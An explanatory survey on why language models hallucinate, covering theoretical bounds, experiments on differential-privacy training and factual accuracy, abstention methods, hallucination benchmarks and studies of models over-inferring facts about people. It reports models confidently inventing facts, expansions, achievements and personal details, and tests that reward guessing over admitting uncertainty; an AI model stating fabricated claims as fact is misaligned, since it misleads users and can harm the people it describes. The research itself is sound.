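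The bound on a model's error rate can be very close to the actual rate, as it is for a person whose birthday never appeared in the training data. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73 per cent. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because they can learn a pattern that separates valid spellings from invalid ones.

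This approach also covers questions from users and training data that contains "I don't know", neither of which was in the 2024 theorem. For arbitrary facts it gives a new version of the monofact bound. With 364 wrong dates per person and N training examples, the error rate is, with probability at least 99 per cent, no lower than

monofact rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

With 1,000 examples, the third term is so large that the bound is useless. With 100 million examples and a monofact rate of 20 per cent, a calibrated model must give a false birthday at least 18 per cent of the time.

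The monofact rate here excludes examples in which the answer was "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that cleaning the training data and adding such examples would not prevent most hallucinations. A calibrated model answers "I don't know" to a question about as often as its training data does, and people rarely publish documents saying that they don't know, for example, a pharmacist's birthday.

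### Can a model avoid this by being badly calibrated?

Both theorems subtract miscalibration, so they leave open whether a model could avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026) answer this in *Innovation* with a simpler property. A model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data.

Their first result is that a model trained on true data can't generate a falsehood if it never innovates, but almost certainly hallucinates if it does. The probability that an innovating model hallucinates at all is at least 1 − K/U, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of statements absent from the training data. The proof picks one unseen statement that the model might generate. Since all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and at most K of them are, the chance that this one is true is at most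 K/U. The proof doesn't assume calibration, but the result covers calibrated models because they innovate whenever any fact is missing from the data.

Their second result concerns the rate. With probability at least 1 − q,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(qU))

for any q between K/U and 1. If K/U is one in 10,000 and q is 1 per cent, then at least 99 per cent of the model's new statements are false, with 99 per cent confidence. The size of the training data does not appear as a separate term. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes empty as the data grows, and they needed an extra assumption to prevent this. Das and Srivastava do without it, so more data alone will not save a model that keeps generating new statements. When they restate their result in terms of missing mass, however, it is weaker than the earlier bound by a factor of K + 1, which is huge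 in any realistic case.

A chatbot that could repeat only its training data would be of little use, so in practice the result means developers have to control which new statements a model generates. Das and Srivastava tried their idea on very simple models that choose each word based on the few words before it. They trained these on 2,350 customer reviews, and the share of new statements closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

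### Lowering the rate on purpose

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2024 theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. They then continued training four small language models on invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job title and employer. Again, models trained on data with lower monofact rates made fewer false statements.

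Next they deliberately made a model worse calibrated by repeating a random 5 per cent of the biographies ten times each late in training. In T5-Small, a Google model from 2019, hallucination fell by about 40 per cent. The repetition moved probability towards facts the model had learned well, so the model made unfounded statements less often. This fits the theorems, which allow a badly calibrated model to hallucinate less.

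The method would probably help a chatbot less than the 40 per cent figure suggests. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent. Moreover, Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model generated without a question. When they asked for a particular fact about a named person, repetition led to no fewer errors than ordinary training. Somebody who asks a chatbot about Maren Oskeld, the imaginary pharmacist, has already chosen the subject, so it doesn't help her that the model, unprompted, would write about someone else.

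Repetition also works against DP, whose protection weakens with every copy if the privacy accounting treats each one as a separate record.

### Private training and rare facts

The algorithm that reaches the monofact rate memorises facts it saw only once, and differential privacy limits this memorisation. If Maren's birthday appears in one record and nothing else in the data hints at the date, a guess is right with probability 1/365. At ε = 1, training on the record can raise that to at most 0.7 per cent, ignoring δ. The limit is 5.5 per cent if the birthday appears in three records and about 41 per cent if it appears in five. The remaining answers are wrong guesses or abstentions.

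Judging by the 1,000 birthday statements, this could roughly double the overall error rate. Of those statements, 200 give a birthday that appears exactly twice, so removing any one of them leaves a single copy in the data. About 20 per cent of new statements should therefore give birthdays that the data contains once, and another 20 per cent should give birthdays it lacks. Ordinary training can memorise the birthdays that appear once and get them right. If DP hides every fact that appears once, a calibrated model has to guess at both groups, and its share of false statements rises from about 20 per cent to about 40 per cent.

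This figure is deduced from the two theories. It assumes that DP training leaves the model calibrated, that the model still learns facts appearing twice or more, and that it never abstains. The noise added in training could invalidate the first assumption, and a strict privacy budget could invalidate the second. Experiments such as Ramesh and Pruthi's are needed to find out how real models behave.

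Abstention is the assumption developers can do the most about. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. By their definition, though, it would be badly calibrated, because it would abstain far more often than people do in writing.

Developers can teach a model to abstain in *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But the incentives often favour guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In November 2025 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, and each made up a different expansion.

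### What the theorems leave open

The monofact bound constrains released chatbots much less than pretrained models, because chatbots have been through post-training. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, show that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. A chatbot may therefore hallucinate far less than the monofact rate. The bound explains why models tend to hallucinate, but only tests can show how much of that tendency remains after post-training.

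The theorems also make simplifying assumptions. In the 2024 version, each document contains at most one fact, and facts never change. Kalai and Vempala accept that real data, with many facts in each document, might lead to fewer hallucinations. The theorems also assume that a model has no basis for rating one unseen statement more likely than another. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a model can reasonably infer that a pharmacist studied pharmacy.

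Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, relax this assumption by adding a *frontier* of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but does not confirm or rule out. If each of these has an even chance of being true, a model that draws on them generates about as many true new statements as false ones. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and those trained on more monofacts made more correct discoveries. So the tendency that produces false statements about people also produces discoveries, which a developer would lose by suppressing every new statement. For Maren, the balance of benefit and harm is much worse, because a guess that she has a criminal conviction will usually be wrong, even though a guess about her degree will usually be right.

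All these bounds count errors regardless of the harm they do. A wrong birthday and an invented conviction each count as one falsehood, and in the 2025 framework a biography with ten false claims counts the same as one with a single false claim. A high overall error rate therefore doesn't imply a high baseline for any particular claim. The model that guesses Maren's birthday is wrong 99.73 per cent of the time, but it gives each wrong date a probability of 1/365.

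## Experiments on facts learned under private training

A model that fails to learn a fact could write less or stay vague rather than state a false one. Earlier research had found that models trained under differential privacy (DP) write somewhat shorter texts. Ramesh and Pruthi tested whether such models make up false statements instead. They trained models with and without DP, had them write short encyclopedia articles, and counted how many of the models' claims the real articles supported.

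### Scoring an article

Ramesh and Pruthi computed FactScore in five steps. Min and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023. It gives the percentage of separate claims in a text that a reference source supports.

1. A language model splits the text into *atomic claims*, each stating one fact. "The pharmacist Maren Oskeld was convicted in 2019" becomes "Maren Oskeld is a pharmacist" and "Maren Oskeld was convicted in 2019".
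2. A filter removes claims that repeat others, because a text could otherwise raise its score by restating one true fact.
3. For each remaining claim, a search program picks out the most relevant passages of the reference source.
4. A language model reads those passages and labels the claim supported or unsupported.
5. The number of supported claims, divided by the number of claims, is the score.

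An article with ten claims, four of them supported, gets a FactScore of 40. FactScore doesn't measure what an article leaves out, so an article whose only claim is true scores 100. An output with no claims gets no score and is excluded from the comparison.

Steps 1 and 4 used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The reference source was the real Wikipedia article, so a true statement that the article omits counts against the model being tested. This fits Ramesh and Pruthi's definition of hallucination, which covers any claim that the training data does not support, even a true one. But a fabricated claim about Maren, the imaginary pharmacist, has to be false, so a fall in FactScore may overstate the rise in the errors that would hurt her.

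### Fine-tuning on new articles

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on their own data. Ramesh and Pruthi fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters. Its pretraining text is public and contains nothing from after 2020, so the model had not seen newer Wikipedia articles. They chose 231 such articles on science and 124 on AI. Older text probably covered many of the science subjects, such as malaria therapy, but most of the AI subjects, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, did not exist in 2020.

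DP training needs a lot of data, so the researchers combined these 355 articles with 20,000 random Wikipedia articles that GPT-J had probably seen before. The 355 articles made up less than 2 per cent of the fine-tuning collection. The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with DP-SGD at ε = 16 and ε = 8. Both budgets are loose. Even at ε = 8, one record may change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly 3,000. The main text describes a record as a sequence of 512 tokens, while an appendix describes it as a whole document.

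Each model then received an article's title and wrote several versions of the article, each about 80 to 90 words long. The table gives the average FactScores. The last column covers 250 older articles that were not in the fine-tuning data but that GPT-J had probably seen in pretraining.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
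| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |

All of these models did badly. Even for the best one, more than 60 per cent of claims on AI topics were unsupported. On the new articles, models fine-tuned with DP scored 2.5 to 6.1 points lower than those fine-tuned without it.

When Ramesh and Pruthi treated every generated article as a separate observation, all four differences were statistically significant. In a second test, which compared the models on the worst article each had written for each topic, the difference at ε = 16 on AI topics was not significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time, above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent.

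GPT-J before fine-tuning is the more useful comparison for Maren, because it represents a model that never saw the new records. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score by 4.8 points on AI topics and 4.0 on science. Fine-tuning at ε = 8 lowered it by 1.3 points on AI topics, which the researchers say may be chance, and raised it by 1.4 on science. As the guarantee leads one to expect, DP removed most of the benefit of the new articles, but there is little sign that it left the model less accurate than before.

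Fine-tuning under DP also did not measurably reduce what GPT-J already knew. On the older articles, the four scores are within about one point of each other, and the ε = 8 model has the highest.

Some other details weaken the case that DP itself causes more false statements:

- The ordinary model trained on batches of 8 records, and the DP models on batches of 4,096. For each pass through the data, the DP models therefore made about 500 times fewer updates, so noise and clipping were not the only differences.
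- The gap depends on which model does the scoring. With a small DeepSeek model as the judge, the science gap at ε = 8 shrank to 1.7 points. When the researchers let the models choose less likely words more often, by raising a setting called *temperature* to 0.7, the gap vanished.
- In another test, they fine-tuned only on articles from before GPT-J's cut-off date and then asked about the new topics. The DP models now did better than the ordinary one, with average scores of 36.7 at ε = 16 and 37.4 at ε = 8 against 32.7 on AI topics. The science averages for this test are too high to fit the quartiles published beside them, but the medians also favour the DP models. There were no new facts here for DP to hide.

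### What human raters found

Five computer science graduate students checked a sample of the AI articles by hand. The sample had 15 topics on which both the ordinary model and the ε = 16 model scored at least 50, and 15 on which both scored below 50. Two students rated each claim on whether it was true and whether the Wikipedia article supported it.

| Average human rating (0 to 1) | Without DP | ε = 16 |
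|---|---|---|
| Truth, higher-scoring articles | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Support, higher-scoring articles | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Truth, lower-scoring articles | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Support, lower-scoring articles | 0.19 | 0.09 |

DP reduced support from the article much more than truth, and in the lower-scoring articles it hardly affected truth at all. FactScore therefore fell partly because fewer claims could be traced to the article, and only partly because more were false. The students agreed with each other fairly well, but less well with the automatic judge. Their agreement with the judge about support was between 0.23 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With only 30 topics, the ratings back up the direction of the automatic result but give little evidence of its size.

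### The same false story, several times

A false claim does more damage if many users receive it. Ramesh and Pruthi grouped near-identical claims from different articles on the same topic to see which claims a model repeated.

One of the topics was AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google that searches for better algorithms. The ordinary model correctly called it a model but wrongly said it generated molecular structures. The ε = 16 model repeatedly described a first-person shooter game with two types of enemies, and the ε = 8 model described a free-to-play video game. Nothing suggests that these descriptions came from the AlphaEvolve article. They more likely arose because the name resembles game titles, just as Maren's job resembles the jobs in news reports about forged prescriptions.

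On AI topics, the number of groups of repeated unsupported claims barely changed, from 494 without DP to 509 at ε = 8. Groups of repeated supported claims fell from 242 to 174, so the ratio of supported to unsupported groups fell from 0.49 to 0.34. A model fine-tuned only on older articles had a ratio of 0.35. By this measure, DP left the model about as prone to repeat unsupported claims as if it had never seen the new articles.

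A developer who relies on the usual quality checks could miss these problems. Many studies of DP training report *perplexity*, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model and is lower for fluent, ordinary prose. The DP models often wrote text with lower perplexity than the ordinary model's but more unsupported claims. The researchers also tried ANADP, a variant that moves noise away from the parameters that seem to matter most. It did not meaningfully improve factual accuracy, and they argue that its privacy proof is wrong.

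### VaultGemma: private training from the start

Google pretrained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, entirely under DP, using the same 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and science articles as for Gemma 2. Sinha and McKenna report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The unit of privacy matters because the sampling procedure could include the same document in the mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Under group privacy, seven copies of a passage about Maren could change the probability of a sentence by a factor of up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Most sources contributed a document fewer than three times, and the true influence may be far smaller than this limit.

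The privacy protection worked well in practice. Sinha and McKenna took about a million passages from the training data, gave each model the first 50 tokens of each one, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found some memorised text in every ordinary Gemma model and none in VaultGemma, even when they counted near-copies.

Ramesh and Pruthi had VaultGemma write articles on the same topics and compared it with three ordinary Gemma models and with GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019.

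| Model | Parameters | AI topics | Science topics | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (ε ≤ 2) | 1 billion | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 49.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored below every ordinary Gemma model on every set, and all the differences were statistically significant. On science, it did no better than GPT-2 XL, which predates the articles, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on them. On AI topics, it scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-2 XL, so a model can learn a good deal about recent subjects at ε = 2 when enough documents cover them.

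It is hard to say how much of the gap between VaultGemma and the other Gemma models comes from DP. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture but has twice as many parameters, and Gemma 3 1B is about the same size but was trained on a different mixture. A clean test would need a model trained without DP but otherwise identical to VaultGemma, and nobody has published one. Most researchers could not run this test themselves because DP pretraining takes too much compute, with VaultGemma's batches containing about 518,000 sequences each.

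In Google's own tests, factual recall seemed to suffer most. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, VaultGemma answered 11.2 per cent correctly, against 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 per cent for GPT-2. On SIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, it scored 46.2 against Gemma 3's 49.3. Guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test, which narrows the gap. Sinha and McKenna judge VaultGemma about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier, and expect better methods to narrow the difference.

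### Where the probability goes

The theorems on hallucination allow a badly calibrated model to make fewer false statements, and Miao and Kearns achieved this in some models by repeating a few facts during training. Noise also disturbs calibration, so it could in principle reduce false statements too. Ramesh and Pruthi tested this in a simulation.

They invented 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places, which can form 25,000 statements of the form "person, food, place", and declared 2,000 of them true. They drew 200 training statements from the true ones, some more often than others. Their model was a table of how often each word followed each other word, and it generated new statements in proportion to those counts. To add DP, they added random noise to every count, including the zeros, and reset negative results to zero. The share of false statements rose steadily with the amount of noise. Repeating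 some facts ten times, as Miao and Kearns had done, reduced that share modestly and unevenly.

A small calculation shows why the noise does this. Suppose one person appears in five training statements, all with the same food. The count for that food is 5, and the counts for the other 24 are 0. One statement can change the counts by 3 in total, so at ε = 1 the standard noise has a scale of 3. The noise makes about half of the zeros positive, and after negative counts are reset to zero, the 24 counts average 1.5 each. They add up to 36, compared with about 5 for the food in the data. The model therefore names the right food only about 12 per cent of the time, and otherwise names foods that nobody linked to that person.

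DP-SGD adds noise to gradients rather than counts, so a real model might behave differently. To check, Ramesh and Pruthi counted how many tokens it took to cover 90 per cent of the next-token probability in their fine-tuned GPT-J models. They also computed an *effective vocabulary size*, which is 1 when all the probability is on one token and 100 when it is split equally among 100 tokens. Both numbers were larger under DP, and larger still at the stricter budget.

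The DP models also had flatter probabilities on the older articles, where their FactScores did not suffer, so flatter probabilities alone do not explain the errors. The researchers think the difference comes from how the models rank the likely tokens. They compared the sets of tokens that covered 90 per cent of the probability in the ordinary model and in the ε = 16 model. The share of all tokens in either set that appeared in both was 0.71 on older articles and 0.62 on new ones. On this account, noise leaves the right word on top when the model has already learned a fact, but raises the probability of wrong words when it has not.

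The overlap figures also fit a simpler explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model new facts, which changes its likely tokens on new articles more than on old ones. Those tokens would then overlap less with the DP model's even if the noise had not changed the order of the tokens. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### How often a fact must recur

Ramesh and Pruthi also measured how often a fact must occur before a model learns it under DP, using invented facts such as "the capital of Zephyria is Mordath". They trained GPT-2 on 30 of these, in six groups of five. Facts in the first group appeared once in every pass through the data, and those in the other groups appeared 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times. There were 15 passes, so the most frequent facts appeared 900 times in all. They counted a group as learned if the model gave the right answer an average probability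 of at least one half.

Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times, and at ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none.

At the loosest private setting, ε = 1,311, the paper gives the threshold for the pretrained GPT-2 as 30 repetitions per pass in one sentence and 7 in a later one. The later sentence compares the 7 with 30 for a GPT-2 that started from random parameters, and only the lower figure fits the "stark gap" the researchers describe between the two models. Either way, ε = 1,311 offers no meaningful privacy, because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor with 570 digits.

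These results show that a model can learn far less than DP allows. At ε = 13, the guarantee allows a single record to multiply the probability of an answer by more than 400,000, yet GPT-2 did not learn a fact that appeared 900 times. Corrections may also have almost no effect.

The thresholds from this test are not a reliable guide to large models. The collection contained only 580 sentences per pass, so each sentence had about an 11 per cent chance of entering any batch of 64. Using each record more often raises ε for a given amount of noise. A noise setting of 0.7 gave ε ≈ 13 in this test, while VaultGemma's slightly lower setting of 0.61 gave ε ≤ 2, because each of its sequences had only about a one in 25,000 chance of entering a batch. VaultGemma's results on AI topics also show that models can learn facts at ε far below 13.

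A larger test suggests that the problem is still serious outside toy data. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) studies synthetic text, a common way to use private documents. A developer fine-tunes a model on the documents under DP, has it write new documents, and trains other models on those. The benchmark measures whether knowledge from the original documents reaches these other models, using two collections. One describes invented creatures, and each tested fact appears in either about 200 records or just one. The other consists of news articles, and at least 200 of them support the answer to each question.

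Synthetic text made without DP passed on much of the knowledge, but the best DP methods generally failed to, even at ε = 100. Liu and colleagues do not expect a DP method to pass on facts that appear in only one record. But they argue that no reasonable version of DP should erase a fact found in hundreds or thousands of independent records, so they treat the failure as a fault of current methods and an open problem. The distinction hardly matters for a little-known person, because few people have hundreds of documents about them.

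Without access to the articles in the news collection, Google's Gemini named Javagal Srinath as the referee of India's cricket match against Pakistan on 14 September 2025. The correct answer was Andy Pycroft, which at least 648 articles in the collection supported.

### Models that were never taught to abstain

In all these experiments, the models wrote an article or gave an answer whenever asked. Ramesh and Pruthi did not try post-training that rewards a model for admitting uncertainty, and they expect it could reduce the problem but not remove it. Their GPT-J and VaultGemma results are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot trained to say "I don't know". The models are also small or old. Nobody has published the same comparison for a current flagship model, and no such model has been pretrained under DP.

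*PrivCert* (Takahashi and Hiraoka, 2026) tested a different way to make a system abstain. The system writes reports about a private collection, such as a set of Yelp reviews. It first proposes statements without looking at the data, for example that reviews of a certain kind of restaurant often complain about the service. For each statement, it calculates the share of records that support it, adds noise to protect privacy, and subtracts a safety margin. It releases the statement only if the result is above a fixed threshold, and otherwise abstains. In the experiments, ordinary DP text generators often made claims with little support in the collection, while the new system rarely did.

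They also prove a limit on how often a private system can release a fact that few records support. Suppose that a system may release an unsupported statement at most 5 per cent of the time, that ε = 1, and that one record is enough to count as support. The system can then release a fact about Maren that appears in exactly one record at most 13.6 per cent of the time. With three records, it can release the fact at least half of the time. A private system that meets the 5 per cent limit must therefore abstain on most questions about people with a single record. A rumour that appears in enough records would also count as supported, even if it were false.

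Noise can also cause false statements at the answering stage. Some chatbots use *retrieval*, looking up documents when a user asks a question, and developers can protect those documents by applying DP while the model writes its answer. *PEARL* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2026) found that DP on its own significantly increased hallucination in this setting. The paper's method applies more of the privacy protection to names and other identifying details, and rewrites sentences on which the model's confidence is low. It reduced hallucination while keeping a DP guarantee, so the trade-off between privacy and accuracy depends partly on where the noise is added.

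### Named people

The experiments above are almost entirely about subjects other than people. Eight of the 355 new articles in Ramesh and Pruthi's collection are biographies, including those of Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, and the physicist Riccardo D'Auria. The paper does not give separate scores for them, and eight would be too few to support a conclusion.

In the closest experiment on facts about people, *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 on profiles of invented authors, then asked "What genre does this author write in?" for each name. The test kept 52 authors whose genre the model always learned in ordinary training. An author counted as known if the right genre appeared in at least one of ten answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 scored 0.135 by guessing.

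They repeated the DP training many times with the same budget, changing only the batch size, the number of steps and the step size, and kept the models that had learned the general task well. At ε = 8, with four differently worded versions of each profile, some models had learned almost nothing about the profiled authors and others scored above 0.8. Because the same budget can produce either result, Maren cannot tell from ε how much a model has learned about a person. Ramesh and Pruthi's fine-tuning results might also look better or worse with other training choices, since they come from only one set at each budget.

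Hu and colleagues were studying leaks, so they scored only correct answers. A low score could mean that the model named the wrong genre every time or that it declined to answer. No known published experiment counts false claims about named people in models trained with and without DP.

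## How often released models invent facts about people

Public chatbots have been through post-training, and some have learned to say "I don't know", so tests of them show how much they still make things up after that training. The tests below give some idea of how often a model makes unsupported claims when it has little information. None of them compares models trained with and without differential privacy (DP), so they don't show whether DP training would change that rate.

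### PersonQA

OpenAI's PersonQA test asks a model questions about people, with publicly available facts as the answers. OpenAI describes it as an evaluation that "aims to elicit hallucinations", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. According to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, OpenAI measured hallucination rates of 16 per cent for o1, 33 per cent for o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini. These figures date from April 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced all three models.

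PersonQA is the only one of these tests that counts wrong answers to questions about real people, but it can only include people about whom somebody has published facts. Maren Oskeld, the imaginary pharmacist, could not be in it, because the testers would have nothing to check the answers against.

OpenAI's more recent hallucination figures have been unstable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Within about three hours, the hallucination rate in the post fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent for Astra and from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rates at 51 per cent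 for Astra and 92 per cent for Sol.

### Guessing on hard questions

The firm's figures come from a test called AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers aimed for ones that only an expert could answer.

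The tested model cannot search the web. Its instructions tell it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the firm calculates

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. The model is therefore wrong on about 12 per cent of all questions, but its hallucination rate is about 57 per cent, because it answers only 21 per cent of questions incorrectly or not at all.

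Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy and questions that it had made public. The new version has 3,000 questions, and its rates are not comparable with earlier ones such as GPT-6 Astra's 51 per cent. The table gives rates on the new version, taken from two Artificial Analysis articles, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for the GPT models and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for Claude. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

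| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| LFM3-1.7B (a small model) | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% |

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score zero. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and o4-mini 24 per cent. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, while o4-mini declined 1 per cent and got 75 per cent wrong. By the AA-Omniscience formula, their hallucination rates would be 33 and 99 per cent. Two models with almost the same knowledge can therefore pose very different risks to Maren.

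The AA-Omniscience rate fits Maren's situation better than an overall error rate does, because a model with no information about her can answer correctly only by luck. The comparison is still rough, because none of the 42 topics is about private people, and a model may detect an unfamiliar name more easily than a court case it has misremembered. Ordinary users also rarely tell a chatbot that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one.

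The grading rules also treat some guesses as abstentions. In one example given to the grader, the tested model answers that it doesn't know which philosopher proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two people, and the correct grade is "not attempted". By that rule, "I'm not certain, but Maren Oskeld may have been convicted of forging prescriptions" would count as an abstention, although an employer who read it might well reject her.

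### Three facts about a user

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested what models add when they know a little about someone. The study used 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and gave the models only three facts about each one. For example, one person mentions working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing last weekend and having a cat that knocked over the coffee. Twelve models did six tasks for each person, such as writing a dating profile or suggesting a birthday gift.

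Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses into 143,616 claims about the users and gave each claim one of four labels:

- *Grounded* claims restate a fact, such as that the user enjoys rock climbing.
- *Reasonable* claims add one step of common sense. A user who mentions watching anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- *Stereotype* claims rely on a group the user belongs to. For example, a software engineer's flat must be modern and functional.
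- *Fabricated* claims have no basis in the three facts, such as that the climber wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure.

The researchers call the last two kinds *over-inference*. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with the model 95 per cent of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. Over-inference ranged from 35 per cent of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49 per cent for the small open model Qwen3-8B, and averaged 41.6 per cent. About a quarter of the claims were grounded.

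| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Total over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

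The letter of recommendation has the most fabricated claims. The prompt asked for a convincing letter, and such letters normally describe achievements, so the models made some up, such as mentoring junior colleagues. A request for a news story about a scandal at Maren's pharmacy would similarly call for descriptions of misconduct, but Sun and colleagues did not test such requests.

Over-inference was also more common for people who fit a stereotype (44.8 per cent) than for people who defied one (37.0 per cent), and all 12 models showed this gap.

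These rates overstate how often the models were wrong, because the labels depend only on the three facts. A guess that matched the hidden profile still counted as over-inference. So did claims that the task made hard to avoid, such as saying that someone who asks for a dating profile is looking for a relationship.

The results are relevant to DP because the people are invented. The training data should contain no records about them, so any details the models add must come from other people's records and the prompt. These details are part of the baseline, which DP does not limit.

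Models were far more accurate when the researchers asked them directly to list what they could infer from the three facts. The same judge rated only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of those inferences as incorrect. A model's assessment of its own claims is a poor way to compare it with other models. Qwen3-8B labelled only 13 per cent of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but had the highest rate according to the judge.

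In a small pilot, models also kept a written memory of two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125, and it removed almost none of them. One user's memory still described an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user mentioned visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt encouraged the models to keep old entries, so the pilot is weak evidence of how fast real systems accumulate errors, but it shows that a guess can stay in memory after the conversation that produced it.

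### Names that a model recognises

The models in *The Personalization Mirage* had no names they could connect to a known person. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) studied the effect of a familiar name. Wang and Song took 995 of the people with the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia and wrote short texts about ordinary people with the same names. Three models had to label each person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only the text, or answer "cannot determine".

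Some texts contradicted what the models had learned about the celebrity, for example by calling the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. All three models followed the text, and none ever gave the celebrity's real details instead.

Other texts left out details such as the celebrity's occupation, age group and country. When one text said only that Sheryl Crow enjoyed walking and grew vegetables, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her an entertainer. The model supplied the occupation in 17.0 per cent of such texts, the age group in 14.9 per cent and the country in 6.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine" for these three details. All three models often inferred gender from the name.

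Of the 359 details that GPT-5.6 Luna filled in, 354 were true of the celebrity. A fact-checker who looked up the name would find them correct, even though the text could be about somebody else. This is a danger for anyone who shares a name with a well-known criminal. However, the study did not cover criminal records, and GPT-5.6 Luna added nothing when only the first name or surname matched the celebrity's.

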